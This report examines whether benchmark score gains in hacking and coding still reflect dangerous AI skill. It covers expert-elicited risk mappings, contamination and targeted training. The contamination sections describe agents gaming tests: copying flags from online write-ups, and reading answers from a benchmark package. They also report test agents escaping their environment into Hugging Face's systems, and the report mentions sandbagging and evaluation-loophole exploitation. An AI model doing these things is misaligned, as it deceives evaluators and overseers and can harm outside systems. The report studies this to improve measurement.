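# Benchmark score gains that no longer track dangerous AI skills

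## From a benchmark score to a probability of harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks test harmless skills such as school mathematics. Others test abilities that an attacker could use, such as breaking into a defended network or helping a novice grow a virus. AI developers, governments and outside researchers treat a high score on one of these as a warning that the model may have the hazardous skill, meaning the real-world ability that the benchmark stands in for. Some risk analysts also attach probabilities to scores. They ask experts how likely a certain harm is if a model reaches a certain score, and they keep the answer for use with later models.

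The answer holds only if the score measures what the experts assumed it measures. Scores can also rise because a model has seen the test answers, its developer trained it on material that resembles the test, the right option is easy to guess, or the grading program accepts invalid solutions. The evidence on how much this has happened in biology and hacking is mixed, and some of it suggests that real skill has risen at least as fast as the scores.

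### Why analysts ask experts what a score means

AI companies mostly manage dangerous abilities through thresholds, adding certain safeguards once a model passes a certain test. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, object that a capability is only the source of a risk. A threshold doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed or what they would cost. They want to support claims such as that a model above a given score will, with 90% confidence, push expected annual damage past $1 billion.

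Such a claim needs evidence about each model. Uplift studies would give the best evidence, since they measure how much AI help improves people's performance on a task. But they are expensive, and each study's results apply to one model, which newer ones soon replace. No one can run a realistic trial with an intelligence service's hackers, either, and reports of real incidents involving AI are still too few for statistics. Benchmarks are cheap and automatic, and they give comparable figures for every model. They also make forecasting possible, because an analyst can describe a future model by supposing that it solves harder tasks than any current one.

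Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, concede that no objectively verifiable data link a benchmark result to a change in an attacker's chances of success. They therefore question experts using a structured procedure, as the nuclear industry does for accidents too rare to estimate from past data. Each answer is an elicited probability, here the chance of harm, or of one step towards it, given a benchmark result. Answers for a range of easier and harder results form a score-to-harm mapping, a table or curve that gives a probability for any score.

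The SaferAI method has six steps. Analysts first choose attack scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. Third, they estimate a baseline for these quantities in a world without useful AI. Fourth, they choose "key risk indicators", the measurements meant to support each estimate, which in practice are benchmarks. Experts then judge how each quantity would change as performance on the benchmark improves. Finally, a simulation draws values at random from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of annual losses.

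The fourth step decides which scores the rest of the method depends on. Murray and colleagues want benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum and which the research community accepts, judging by citations and leaderboards. The tasks should be realistic, resemble steps in an attack, and be possible to rank by difficulty, and no other AI model should do the grading. None of these criteria concerns whether the tasks or their solutions are public. Requiring community acceptance may even be counterproductive, since developers have the most reason to train for widely cited benchmarks.

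### The nine cyber risk models

SaferAI and its partners applied the method to hacking and built nine risk models. They range from an amateur who gets into a company's mailbox and alters an invoice to a leading state agency engaged in espionage. The models in between cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity utilities.

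All nine draw on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), hacking exercises in which a player must find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. BountyBench uses 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The analysts generally used Cybench for stages that require cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for breaking into the kind of software that companies run. They acknowledge that neither benchmark has much to do with tricking people by email.

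An attack succeeds only if each of its stages does, so the chance of success is a product:

P(attack succeeds | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the stages, each conditional on the one before, and B is the model's result on the benchmark assigned to that stage. The same result enters many factors, so if it overstates the model's skill, it raises all of them together and the errors do not average out.

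Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small firms. That model required 50 estimates per expert in every round (ten quantities at five difficulty levels each), and nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part. For the other eight, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts. On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans' (within 6% on average), but they often gave much lower numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, and the two groups' total risk estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk above the baseline, and an AI system that solved every benchmark task raised it considerably more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

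The use of simulated experts remains contentious. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants were uneasy about its lack of empirical validation, but many wanted to see it tested because few people know both a risk domain and AI development, and because the procedure is expensive. The basic design, benchmarks followed by expert elicitation, has held up better. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies AI models as stand-ins for expert panels, still treats it as the way to estimate cyber risk.

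### The question the experts answer

For each benchmark, the analysts pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts imagine a model that can solve it but nothing harder, and estimate the quantity in question, such as the probability that a crime group with full access to the model would produce a working piece of malware.

Murray and colleagues define the "hardest" task a model can solve as one it solves more than nine times out of ten, while also solving the easier tasks and mostly failing at harder ones. They encourage the experts to consider what else a model must be able to do if it can solve that task. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate a second time. This is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate,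 Aggregate), a variant of the older Delphi method. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the organisers average the final answers without pressing for agreement.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller trial, a two-hour online workshop. In its scenario, a crime group sends carefully targeted emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malware, spreads through the network and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts judged only the malware step, assuming that the emails had worked and that the group could use the AI model without restrictions. As a starting point, the organisers gave them an estimate by professional forecasters in another study that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI.

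Cybench suited the purpose because it measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. From its 40 tasks, the organisers chose five related to attack, particularly malware. The table gives the experts' revised estimates for each task. The organisers split the experts into two groups, A and B, and separated colleagues from the same organisation.

| Task | Fastest human team | What the solver has to do | Group A | Group B |
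|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | Find two halves of a flag in a malicious script | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | Exploit a memory error in a small network program | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | Get a command past a filter that bans most characters | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | Break out of a restricted Python environment | 55–60% | 33% |
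| Frog WAF | 330 min | Get past a web firewall and run commands on the server | 70–75% | 38% |

Each task took fifteen minutes, with seven and a half for reading and a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision. Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted and nine came. Two left after an hour, so seven answered everything. The organisers then excluded two experts who had misread the question. The published appendix has complete answers from only five people, three in group A and two in group B.

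Murray and colleagues drew a curve from these answers. It put the group's chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In government tests, those models had reliably solved most tasks that took human teams up to 32 minutes, but few that took longer. The estimate was 40–65% for a model that solved all of Cybench.

The experts agreed less than the second range suggests. None of their five final answers for the hardest task falls within it. Two said 38%, two said 70% and one said 75%. The average is about 58%, but nobody in the workshop gave an answer close to that.

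### Why the two groups disagreed

Both groups had the same materials and a similar mix of members. Group A reasoned that a model able to solve complex technical problems would greatly help the many crime groups with modest technical ability. It also thought the harder tasks were close to real malware work. One member said good attackers work hard to avoid firewalls like the one in the last task. Group B saw a CTF as an isolated puzzle. It reasoned that writing and using malware in a real company means handling many connected problems at once, so a model could solve every puzzle and still add little. It also thought few criminals know how to set up an AI model to work effectively.

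Some of the gap probably comes from the discussions. One member of group B first put the chance at 75% for the easiest task, then lowered it to 30% after hearing the others. After the last discussion, another wrote that estimates should be anchored more on whether a task resembled a real network than on whether it was hard. The groups had two or three people by the end, so one persuasive speaker could account for much of the difference. Participants also told the organisers that they felt some pull to raise their estimate with every task just because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

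Still, there is a real disagreement about how much CTF skill helps a criminal, and Murray and colleagues point out that more CTF results would not resolve it. They recommend studying human attackers with and without AI help. They also suggest treating group B's figures as a cautious lower bound, which is reasonable if the models really have the skill that the tasks call for. Group B had discounted the value of CTF skill but had no reason to consider whether a model might pass a CTF without that skill.

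### What the question takes for granted

The question works by letting one task stand for a whole level of ability, and that requires several assumptions about the model.

For one success on a five-hour problem to reveal much about the other tasks, the model must also solve every easier task. This was a fair approximation for the models tested up to early 2025, which rarely solved a slow task while failing quicker ones. By December 2025 the assumption was treated more cautiously, because different models may pass the tasks in different orders, which forces the analyst to approximate. Solving time is also a rough guide to difficulty, because it records the fastest team and because some tasks take a long time only because they are tedious or require one obscure piece of knowledge.

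The model must also be reliable, but the pilot didn't specify how reliable. Participants asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and in one attempt or several, and the organisers noticed that people were answering with slightly different understandings. The later rule of nine successes in ten clarifies this for the experts. But in their description of the cyber models, Murray and colleagues use a weaker standard, defining a model's level as the hardest task it completes in a single-sample test. A model that solves a task half the time will pass a single attempt half the time, and the analyst may then use a probability meant for a much more reliable model. This can overstate the risk even if nobody has seen an answer in advance.

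The last assumption, that solving the task implies broader abilities, matters most. The experts often made this kind of inference in their notes from the pilot. One reasoned that a model able to take apart a backdoor could very likely write one, and later expected the skills behind the firewall task to carry over to other reasoning problems. Another thought that a model able to work under the tight restrictions of Unbreakable would probably help attackers spread through a network and avoid detection. These inferences are reasonable for a person who has solved the task, and for a model provided that it worked out the solution.

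One expert did raise this kind of doubt, noting that there was "extensive literature on python jailbreaking", so success on Unbreakable might not mean the model could do other, more useful things. This expert rated a model at that level lower than one at the level of Network Tools (40% against 45%), although human teams had needed three times as long for Unbreakable. So experts can allow for public knowledge when they see it. But they did so for a particular task and for the models they had in mind in early 2025, and nobody can do it in advance for training data that does not exist yet.

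Yet the estimates are meant to be applied to later AI models. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues hope their curve could provide "indicative probability estimates for future models based on their Cybench performance scores". The nine later risk models have the same purpose, so the analysts ask the experts once and look up each new score in the mapping. Cybench scores rose quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55 to 60% later that year. In biology, forecasters similarly estimated the risk of an epidemic from a hypothetical result on a virology test.

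### Decoupling, a constant gap and saturation

Decoupling occurs when a rise in score no longer indicates the rise in skill that it once did. It differs from the ordinary gap between a test and the real world, which every benchmark has and which already existed when the experts answered.

Suppose researchers keep back an audit set of fresh tasks that need the same skill as the benchmark and that no model can have seen or trained for. One model scores 40% on the benchmark and 30% on the audit set. Its successor scores 60% and 50%. The benchmark overstates both models' skill by ten points, so the 20-point rise in score reflects a 20-point rise in skill. An expert who knows about the gap can correct for it once and keep using the same mapping from score to probability of harm. Now suppose a third model scores 80% on the benchmark. If it scores 70% on the audit set, the same correction still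 works. If it scores only 55%, its benchmark score has risen by 20 points and its skill by five. The other 15 points are score inflation, the part of a score gain that does not carry over to fresh tasks needing the same skill. The probability that experts assigned to a score of 80% then no longer applies to this model.

Group B thought that solving CTF puzzles is less useful in a real network than it appears. They treated this gap as constant, and their estimates, which reach only 38%, already account for it. Inflated scores would still mislead them, because they assumed that the model can at least solve the puzzles.

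A model's skill can also grow without its score showing it. Testers may not draw out everything a model can do, or a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such errors, once added to the risk models, would outweigh every other parameter, because it would lower all the estimates together. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed because models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole can also raise a score, by earning a model points for a task it did not do.

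A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. Saturation is easy to confuse with decoupling, because both make the score uninformative. A benchmark can saturate because models have become very good at what it tests or, as Murray and colleagues note, because developers trained them on its data. If the skill is real, the elicited probability may be too low, because the mapping stops at the benchmark's hardest tasks and the models can perhaps do far harder ones. In the pilot, the hardest sampled task took the fastest team five and a half hours, and only one of the 40 Cybench tasks took much longer, about a day. If the models learned the answers, the probability is too high, possibly far too high.

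SaferAI deals with saturation by choosing benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. This leaves room for scores to rise and lets the experts imagine what a higher score would mean. It doesn't prevent inflation, which can begin at any score. A model's score might rise from 20% to 55% partly because its training data included some of the solutions, and the benchmark would still look unsaturated.

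## Contamination: test answers in the training data or online

Contamination means that a model has had access to a benchmark's tasks or answers, either in its training data or during the test. Hacking benchmarks are especially vulnerable because many reuse challenges from old capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions to make their tasks realistic. After these competitions, players publish step-by-step solutions, and organisers often post the challenges and solutions too. The answers may have been online for years by the time anyone tests a model.

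### Answers in the training data

NYU CTF Bench, a set of hacking tasks released in 2024, is a typical case. Its tasks come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Developers train language models largely on web text, up to a cutoff date. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) lists the developers' stated cutoffs as April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and early 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three could have trained on write-ups of every task.

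A model trained on a write-up of a task may be able to reproduce parts of it. The task's name or description can then be enough for the model to recall the flag, or the trick that leads to it. The grader checks only the flag, so it records a success whether the model worked out the solution or recalled it.

Recalling a technique is harder to classify as contamination than recalling a flag, because human experts also learn from write-ups and a technique from an old challenge may work against a real system. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, therefore define contamination relative to the ability under test, so that prior access counts only if it lets the model earn its score by means other than that ability. A model that learns a general method from hundreds of write-ups has gained hazardous skill, while one that knows which line to change in one old challenge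 has gained very little.

Contamination can stop score gains from tracking skill, as well as inflate scores by a constant amount. A benchmark's tasks stay the same while copies and discussions of them accumulate online, and each new model usually has a later training cutoff than the one before. More of a newer model's score may therefore come from leaked answers.

### Why filters miss paraphrases and translations

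Developers can search their training data for test items and delete what they find. The usual method looks for n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that also appear in the test. It catches a page that copies the task, but not a write-up that paraphrases it. It also misses translations, which share almost no runs of words with the English original but reveal just as much.

Training on reworded test items can raise a model's score as much as training on exact copies. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model, fairly small even then, to the level of GPT-4.

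Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique code, in their files so that AI developers can find those files and remove them from training data. The string doesn't help developers find a solution that a player posted years earlier without it. If a developer keeps its training data and the model's internals private, outsiders can't confirm that the removal worked, because questioning the model may reveal a leak but can't rule one out.

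### Answers found during the test

Many tests now run the model as an agent that can issue commands, read files and often search the web. Such an agent can find an answer that was never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides this into three levels. At the mildest, the search results include addresses that contain the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The agent has not opened any of these pages yet, but its search has moved from the subject towards the test. At the next level, it retrieves the question's context, such as the article the question was based on. At the worst, it opens a page with both the question and the correct answer, and only has to copy the answer. A single run can pass through several levels.

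The answer can also be in the task's own files. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a programming task that includes the project's version history, which contains the later fix. Cutting off internet access does not remove that answer. In an extreme case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the breach had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that the agents were seeking the scoring program. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety settings for the test, and one incident does not show how common such escapes are.

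Testers can prevent most lookups by switching off web access, but they then miss part of the threat, because criminals search the web. Human CTF players do too, and they normally begin by reading about the type of flaw and similar cases. Lee and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, since an agent with search may find the answer and an agent without it can't show its full ability. Finding a public report on a flaw in real software would help a criminal, but a real attack has no published flag to find, because companies don't publish the solutions to their own defences.

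### Safeguards and what gets past them

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds by the safeguard each one gets around, from leaks that are easy to prevent to leaks that almost no safeguard stops.

| Kind | What reaches the model | Safeguard it gets past | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording or language | Exact-match filters, if someone has reworded it | Keeping the items private |
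| Derivative | The document behind the item, such as a public report on a flaw | Keeping the items private | Tracking sources; tasks that combine several of them |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to work out | Tracking sources, which are older than the outcome | Tasks whose outcome nobody knew at the cutoff |
| Distributional | The usual pattern of such items | Writing new items after the cutoff | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting the difference |
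| Acquired | The answer itself, during the test | Every safeguard on training data | Isolation, cleaned files, reading the logs |

A private test set stops only direct contamination, although developers often treat it as a complete solution. Derivative contamination is a particular problem in security, law and medicine, where experts usually have to publish the correct answer before anyone can write a question about it. There is no sharp line between distributional contamination and training aimed at the benchmark, which can raise a score without any leak.

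Unlike other forms of contamination, obtaining answers during a test depends on the particular run. The same model may copy a benchmark's answers in one laboratory and have no chance to do so in another. The benchmark's makers can't vouch for a score that someone else produced, so the tester has to record whether the agent had web access and whether anyone read the logs.

Testers rarely report in full how they guarded against contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 38 documents, which included developers' reports on their models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. About 5% fully described a safeguard against direct contamination, and none covered all five kinds of contamination. In 21 of the documents, the model could access information during the test. One of these fully described how the testers had isolated or monitored the run, and seven more mentioned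 it. The coders often disagreed about when this risk, called acquired contamination, applied, so these last counts are rough. Still, an analyst who uses a published score in a score-to-harm mapping will usually not know under what conditions the model got it.

### Old challenges against live competitions

Lee and colleagues at KAIST compared agents on old and new CTF challenges. For the new ones, they entered the agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025, while human teams were still competing and before write-ups existed. All the agents played through one team account. A program between them and the competition server kept each agent from seeing what the others had solved, and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. For the old ones, the same agents attempted 180 of the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, after the team excluded some that were broken or had been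 used during development.

The tests paired three models with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a budget of about $3 per attempt, and one correct flag counted as a success.

| Model | Agent program | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
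| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

The live percentages work out to only nine to seventeen solved challenges out of 176, but all six pairings did two to three times as well on the old tasks as on the live ones.

The live challenges may have been harder, so Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives to each event. The weights reflect participation, results and community votes. They averaged 39.6 for the live events and 31.6 for the events behind NYU CTF Bench, so by this measure the live events were somewhat harder on average. But only two of the five live events, with weights of 55 and 69, were above or near the top of the benchmark's range. The other three had weights between 24 and 25, almost exactly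 the benchmark's median.

Difficulty therefore probably explains some of the gap. The weights can't show how much, because they apply to whole events and the agents solved only a few of the easier challenges in each. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two causes and call their results "indicative rather than definitive".

Even if leaked answers explained the whole gap, the table would not show decoupling, because the three models ranked in the same order on old and new tasks and the benchmark overstated each of them by a similar factor. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the latest training cutoff, did not gain noticeably more from the old tasks than GPT-4.1 did. But all three cutoffs came after the last of the benchmark's competitions, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens as write-ups accumulate over several generations of models.

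### The 71 "memorization events"

Experiments that keep the tasks the same avoid the problem of differing difficulty. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on AI systems that test defences by attacking them. Its summary table lists 71 memorisation events detected by CTFusion and a 29% drop in success after their removal. Both figures come from Lee and colleagues, but from separate experiments, neither of which removed memorised answers.

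Lee and colleagues reran D-CIPHER on NYU CTF Bench with a search tool, and its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solved tasks out of 540 (180 for each of three models). In the logs they found 71 attempts that used an existing solution from the web. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a public write-up in the other eight. One agent installed a software package released with the benchmark, which contained every answer, and read the flag from it.

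These lookups could account for most or all of the 62 extra solved tasks, but the exact share is unclear because the logs count attempts, and an agent had up to three at each task. Some of the gain was legitimate. On one challenge, the agent read a general tutorial and applied it to the program to work out the attack. The instructions also encouraged lookups by requiring every run to start with a web search, and the sample plan for one category included researching "techniques and solutions". An agent without these instructions might copy less.

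The 29% drop came from a change in the prompt, with no web search involved. Lee and colleagues told the agent to use no prior knowledge of the task and to rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1's score fell from 14.4% to 9.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12.8% to 10.0%. Together, the two models solved 35 of 360 tasks, down from 49, a fall of 3.9 percentage points, or 29%.

Lee and colleagues read this as a sign that much of the earlier success came from recalled solutions. That is possible, but an instruction can't make a model forget its training. The instruction may also have discouraged the model from using ordinary security knowledge, which would lower its score without any contamination. And if the two runs were independent samples, a gap of 14 tasks would arise by chance about one time in ten. For a similar reason, Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions to the model as a safeguard,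 because the result would then depend on whether the model followed them.

### Rewriting the tasks

Another approach is to change a challenge's code without changing its vulnerability. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 challenges that leading models could already solve, two from Cybench and 14 from the easier InterCode-CTF benchmark. A program produced 23 altered versions of each challenge. It renamed variables and functions, inserted loops, conditions, functions or comments that had no effect, combined these changes, or scrambled the code with a tool meant to make it unreadable. The team ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

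Renaming or adding one kind of useless code made little difference, and models still succeeded in roughly 80% to 95% of runs. Combining all four kinds of insertion lowered the success rate to 64%, and adding renaming lowered it to 56%. On scrambled code, the success rate was between 23% and 29%.

This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that models recognise a familiar file and repeat a stored answer. But scrambling the code does not change the flag, so a model that remembered the flag could still have submitted it. A model that remembered the method could also still use it after renaming, because the same attack works on every version. The experiment covered only easy challenges. Nearly all the models solved every version of three of them, and the two from Cybench provide little evidence about the harder tasks on which risk estimates depend.

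### Tracing how an agent got the flag

A CTF score records only that the agent submitted the right flag. The run's log contains every command and every response, so it can often show where the flag came from. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four benchmarks.

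Their program puts the steps of each run in order and finds where the flag first appears. Two AI models then separately judge which step, if any, was the first real attack on the target. If the target revealed the flag after such an attack, the run counts as a genuine solution. If the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, human reviewers decided whether the agent had worked it out, remembered it or guessed. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 runs without seeing the program's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of a genuine solution and 86.7% of its verdicts of no real attack.

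The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% by executing an attack and 10.9% through reasoning that the reviewers could verify. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support. In 151 of these cases, the flag was exposed in the task's environment, so the agent could read it without an attack. Only 17 involved recall or an outside lookup, less than 2% of all the flags.

In one of the 17, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it had to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target's server, went to the organisers' public code repository and took the flag from a write-up.

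The 17 cases are a lower limit on contamination, because an agent that recalls a write-up and carries out its steps looks exactly like one that discovered the attack, and the program counts both as genuine. How to classify the 151 exposed flags is also debatable. Milner and colleagues treat them as flaws in the tasks, but Angulo and colleagues would count an answer left in the test environment as acquired contamination.

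Cybench, which SaferAI's hacking risk models rely on, did worst, with 31% of its recovered flags unsupported. The test set-up may have made this share unusually high. The agents recovered flags in only about 36% of Cybench runs, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had solved more than half of the tasks in other tests. Network failures, like the one that led Claude Opus 4.8 to the repository, block the intended attack and leave only the shortcut. We therefore can't assume that the 31% applies to Cybench scores from other laboratories.

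Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. The reduction varied much more between benchmarks, from 11% to 30%. For models of the same generation, this again looks more like a constant gap than decoupling, and it suggests that analysts could calculate one correction for each benchmark. It is unknown whether those corrections would still fit the next generation.

### SWE-bench Verified

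The most direct proof that training data can contain test answers comes from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source projects. The model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the result. The benchmark does not measure hacking, but OpenAI tracks this kind of programming skill as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

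The company had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly in the tests. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a detail that the bug report never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others did so because they checked for features outside the report.

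OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the correct repair, so a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three questioned models reproduced an original repair or the exact wording of a report for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identifier. These results show that all three had seen test material, but not how many points they gained from it.

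Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a model that has seen the answer can supply it, while one that hasn't is more likely to fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the bug report did not ask for and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI traced this to public release notes, which would have stayed in the training data even if the test had been kept private.

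Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The best published score had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by luck or good judgement, but the effect of leaked knowledge could be as large as the progress that people were trying to measure. The flaws affect about 82 tasks, so an uncontaminated model would need luck to score much above 84%. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks.

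### EVMbench

OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. The benchmark tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the benchmark two weeks later.

The benchmark has 120 flaws from 40 audits, mostly public contests in 2024 and 2025. Its makers disabled web access during the test to block lookups and added a canary string to help keep the benchmark out of future training data. Neither measure prevents earlier training on contest reports that were already online. OpenZeppelin inferred from the models' training cutoffs (May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2) that both had probably trained on many of the reports. Unlike OpenAI, OpenZeppelin did not get a model to reproduce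 any of the material.

To avoid the problem, OpenZeppelin's researchers looked at audits from after August 2025, which those models could not have seen. They found four supposedly severe flaws that an attacker could not exploit, so a model that correctly ignored them would lose points. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the result, but other specialists can check its objections, which concern how the code behaves.

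## Training aimed at the benchmark

A developer can raise a benchmark score without leaked answers by training the model on material built to resemble the benchmark's tasks or format. Private test sets and filters that look for copies don't prevent this targeted training, because the training tasks are new.

The most direct method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call the combination of tasks, tools and scoring program an environment. An environment modelled on a CTF benchmark would contain small vulnerable systems, a command line and a reward for the right flag. A program could generate thousands of these systems by planting known kinds of flaw. Developers are investing heavily in environments for particular industries, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability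 + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Developers also have easier ways to aim training at a benchmark. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can use a few test prompts as patterns for synthetic ones, or use a test's mix of topics to decide how much of each kind of data to train on.

### Skill, a slice of it, or only the format

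Training aimed at a benchmark does not necessarily inflate its scores. People learn to hack partly by playing capture-the-flag (CTF) games, and a model that practises on thousands of vulnerable systems may learn to read unfamiliar code, notice a memory error and build an attack on it. If it can then do the same to software that was not prepared as an exercise, its higher score reflects an increase in dangerous skill.

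The training may also teach only a small part of the skill. If most of a benchmark's web challenges involve the same few flaws, a model can become excellent at finding those but remain poor at finding others, or at moving through a company's network after breaking in.

A model trained on a benchmark may learn little more than its format. On capture-the-flag tasks, it may learn what a flag looks like, where it usually sits, how to spend a limited number of attempts and when to submit. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this exam-oriented competence, the ability to produce right answers under fixed answering formats and judging rules. If the previous model knew how to solve tasks but submitted its flags in the wrong form, learning the format can make the score more accurate, but an analyst would still be wrong to read the rise as new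 skill.

New tasks separate these outcomes only if they differ from the benchmark in the right way:

| What the training taught | New tasks, same kind and format | Same kind of task, new format | Other tasks that need the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill itself | Better | Better | Better |
| A narrow slice | Better | Better | No better |
| Only the format | Better | No better | No better |

Actual training probably produces a mixture. A new set of CTFs that followed the benchmark's pattern would show an improvement in every row, so it would reveal memorised answers but not a gain limited to the benchmark's format.

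### An experiment with Chatbot Arena data

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of targeted training on Chatbot Arena, a chat leaderboard. Visitors to the site type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Some prompts recur, which makes the test easier to train for than one would expect when visitors are constantly writing new ones. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

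The team trained three copies of a small model with seven billion parameters, giving each the same amount of training but a different share of data from the Arena. It then tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged whether each answer beat one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
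|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30%, but the MMLU score did not rise. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific and do not reflect broader ability.

But MMLU is a weak check on that conclusion. It tests knowledge, while the Arena rewards answers that people like, so a model could become a much better conversation partner without knowing any more. Testing the model on fresh prompts from people who don't use the Arena, with different judges, would show whether the chat skill was real. The experiment does establish that a modest amount of test-like data can raise one test score a lot while another barely changes. Several members of the team disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

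### Tuning the prompt and the agent software

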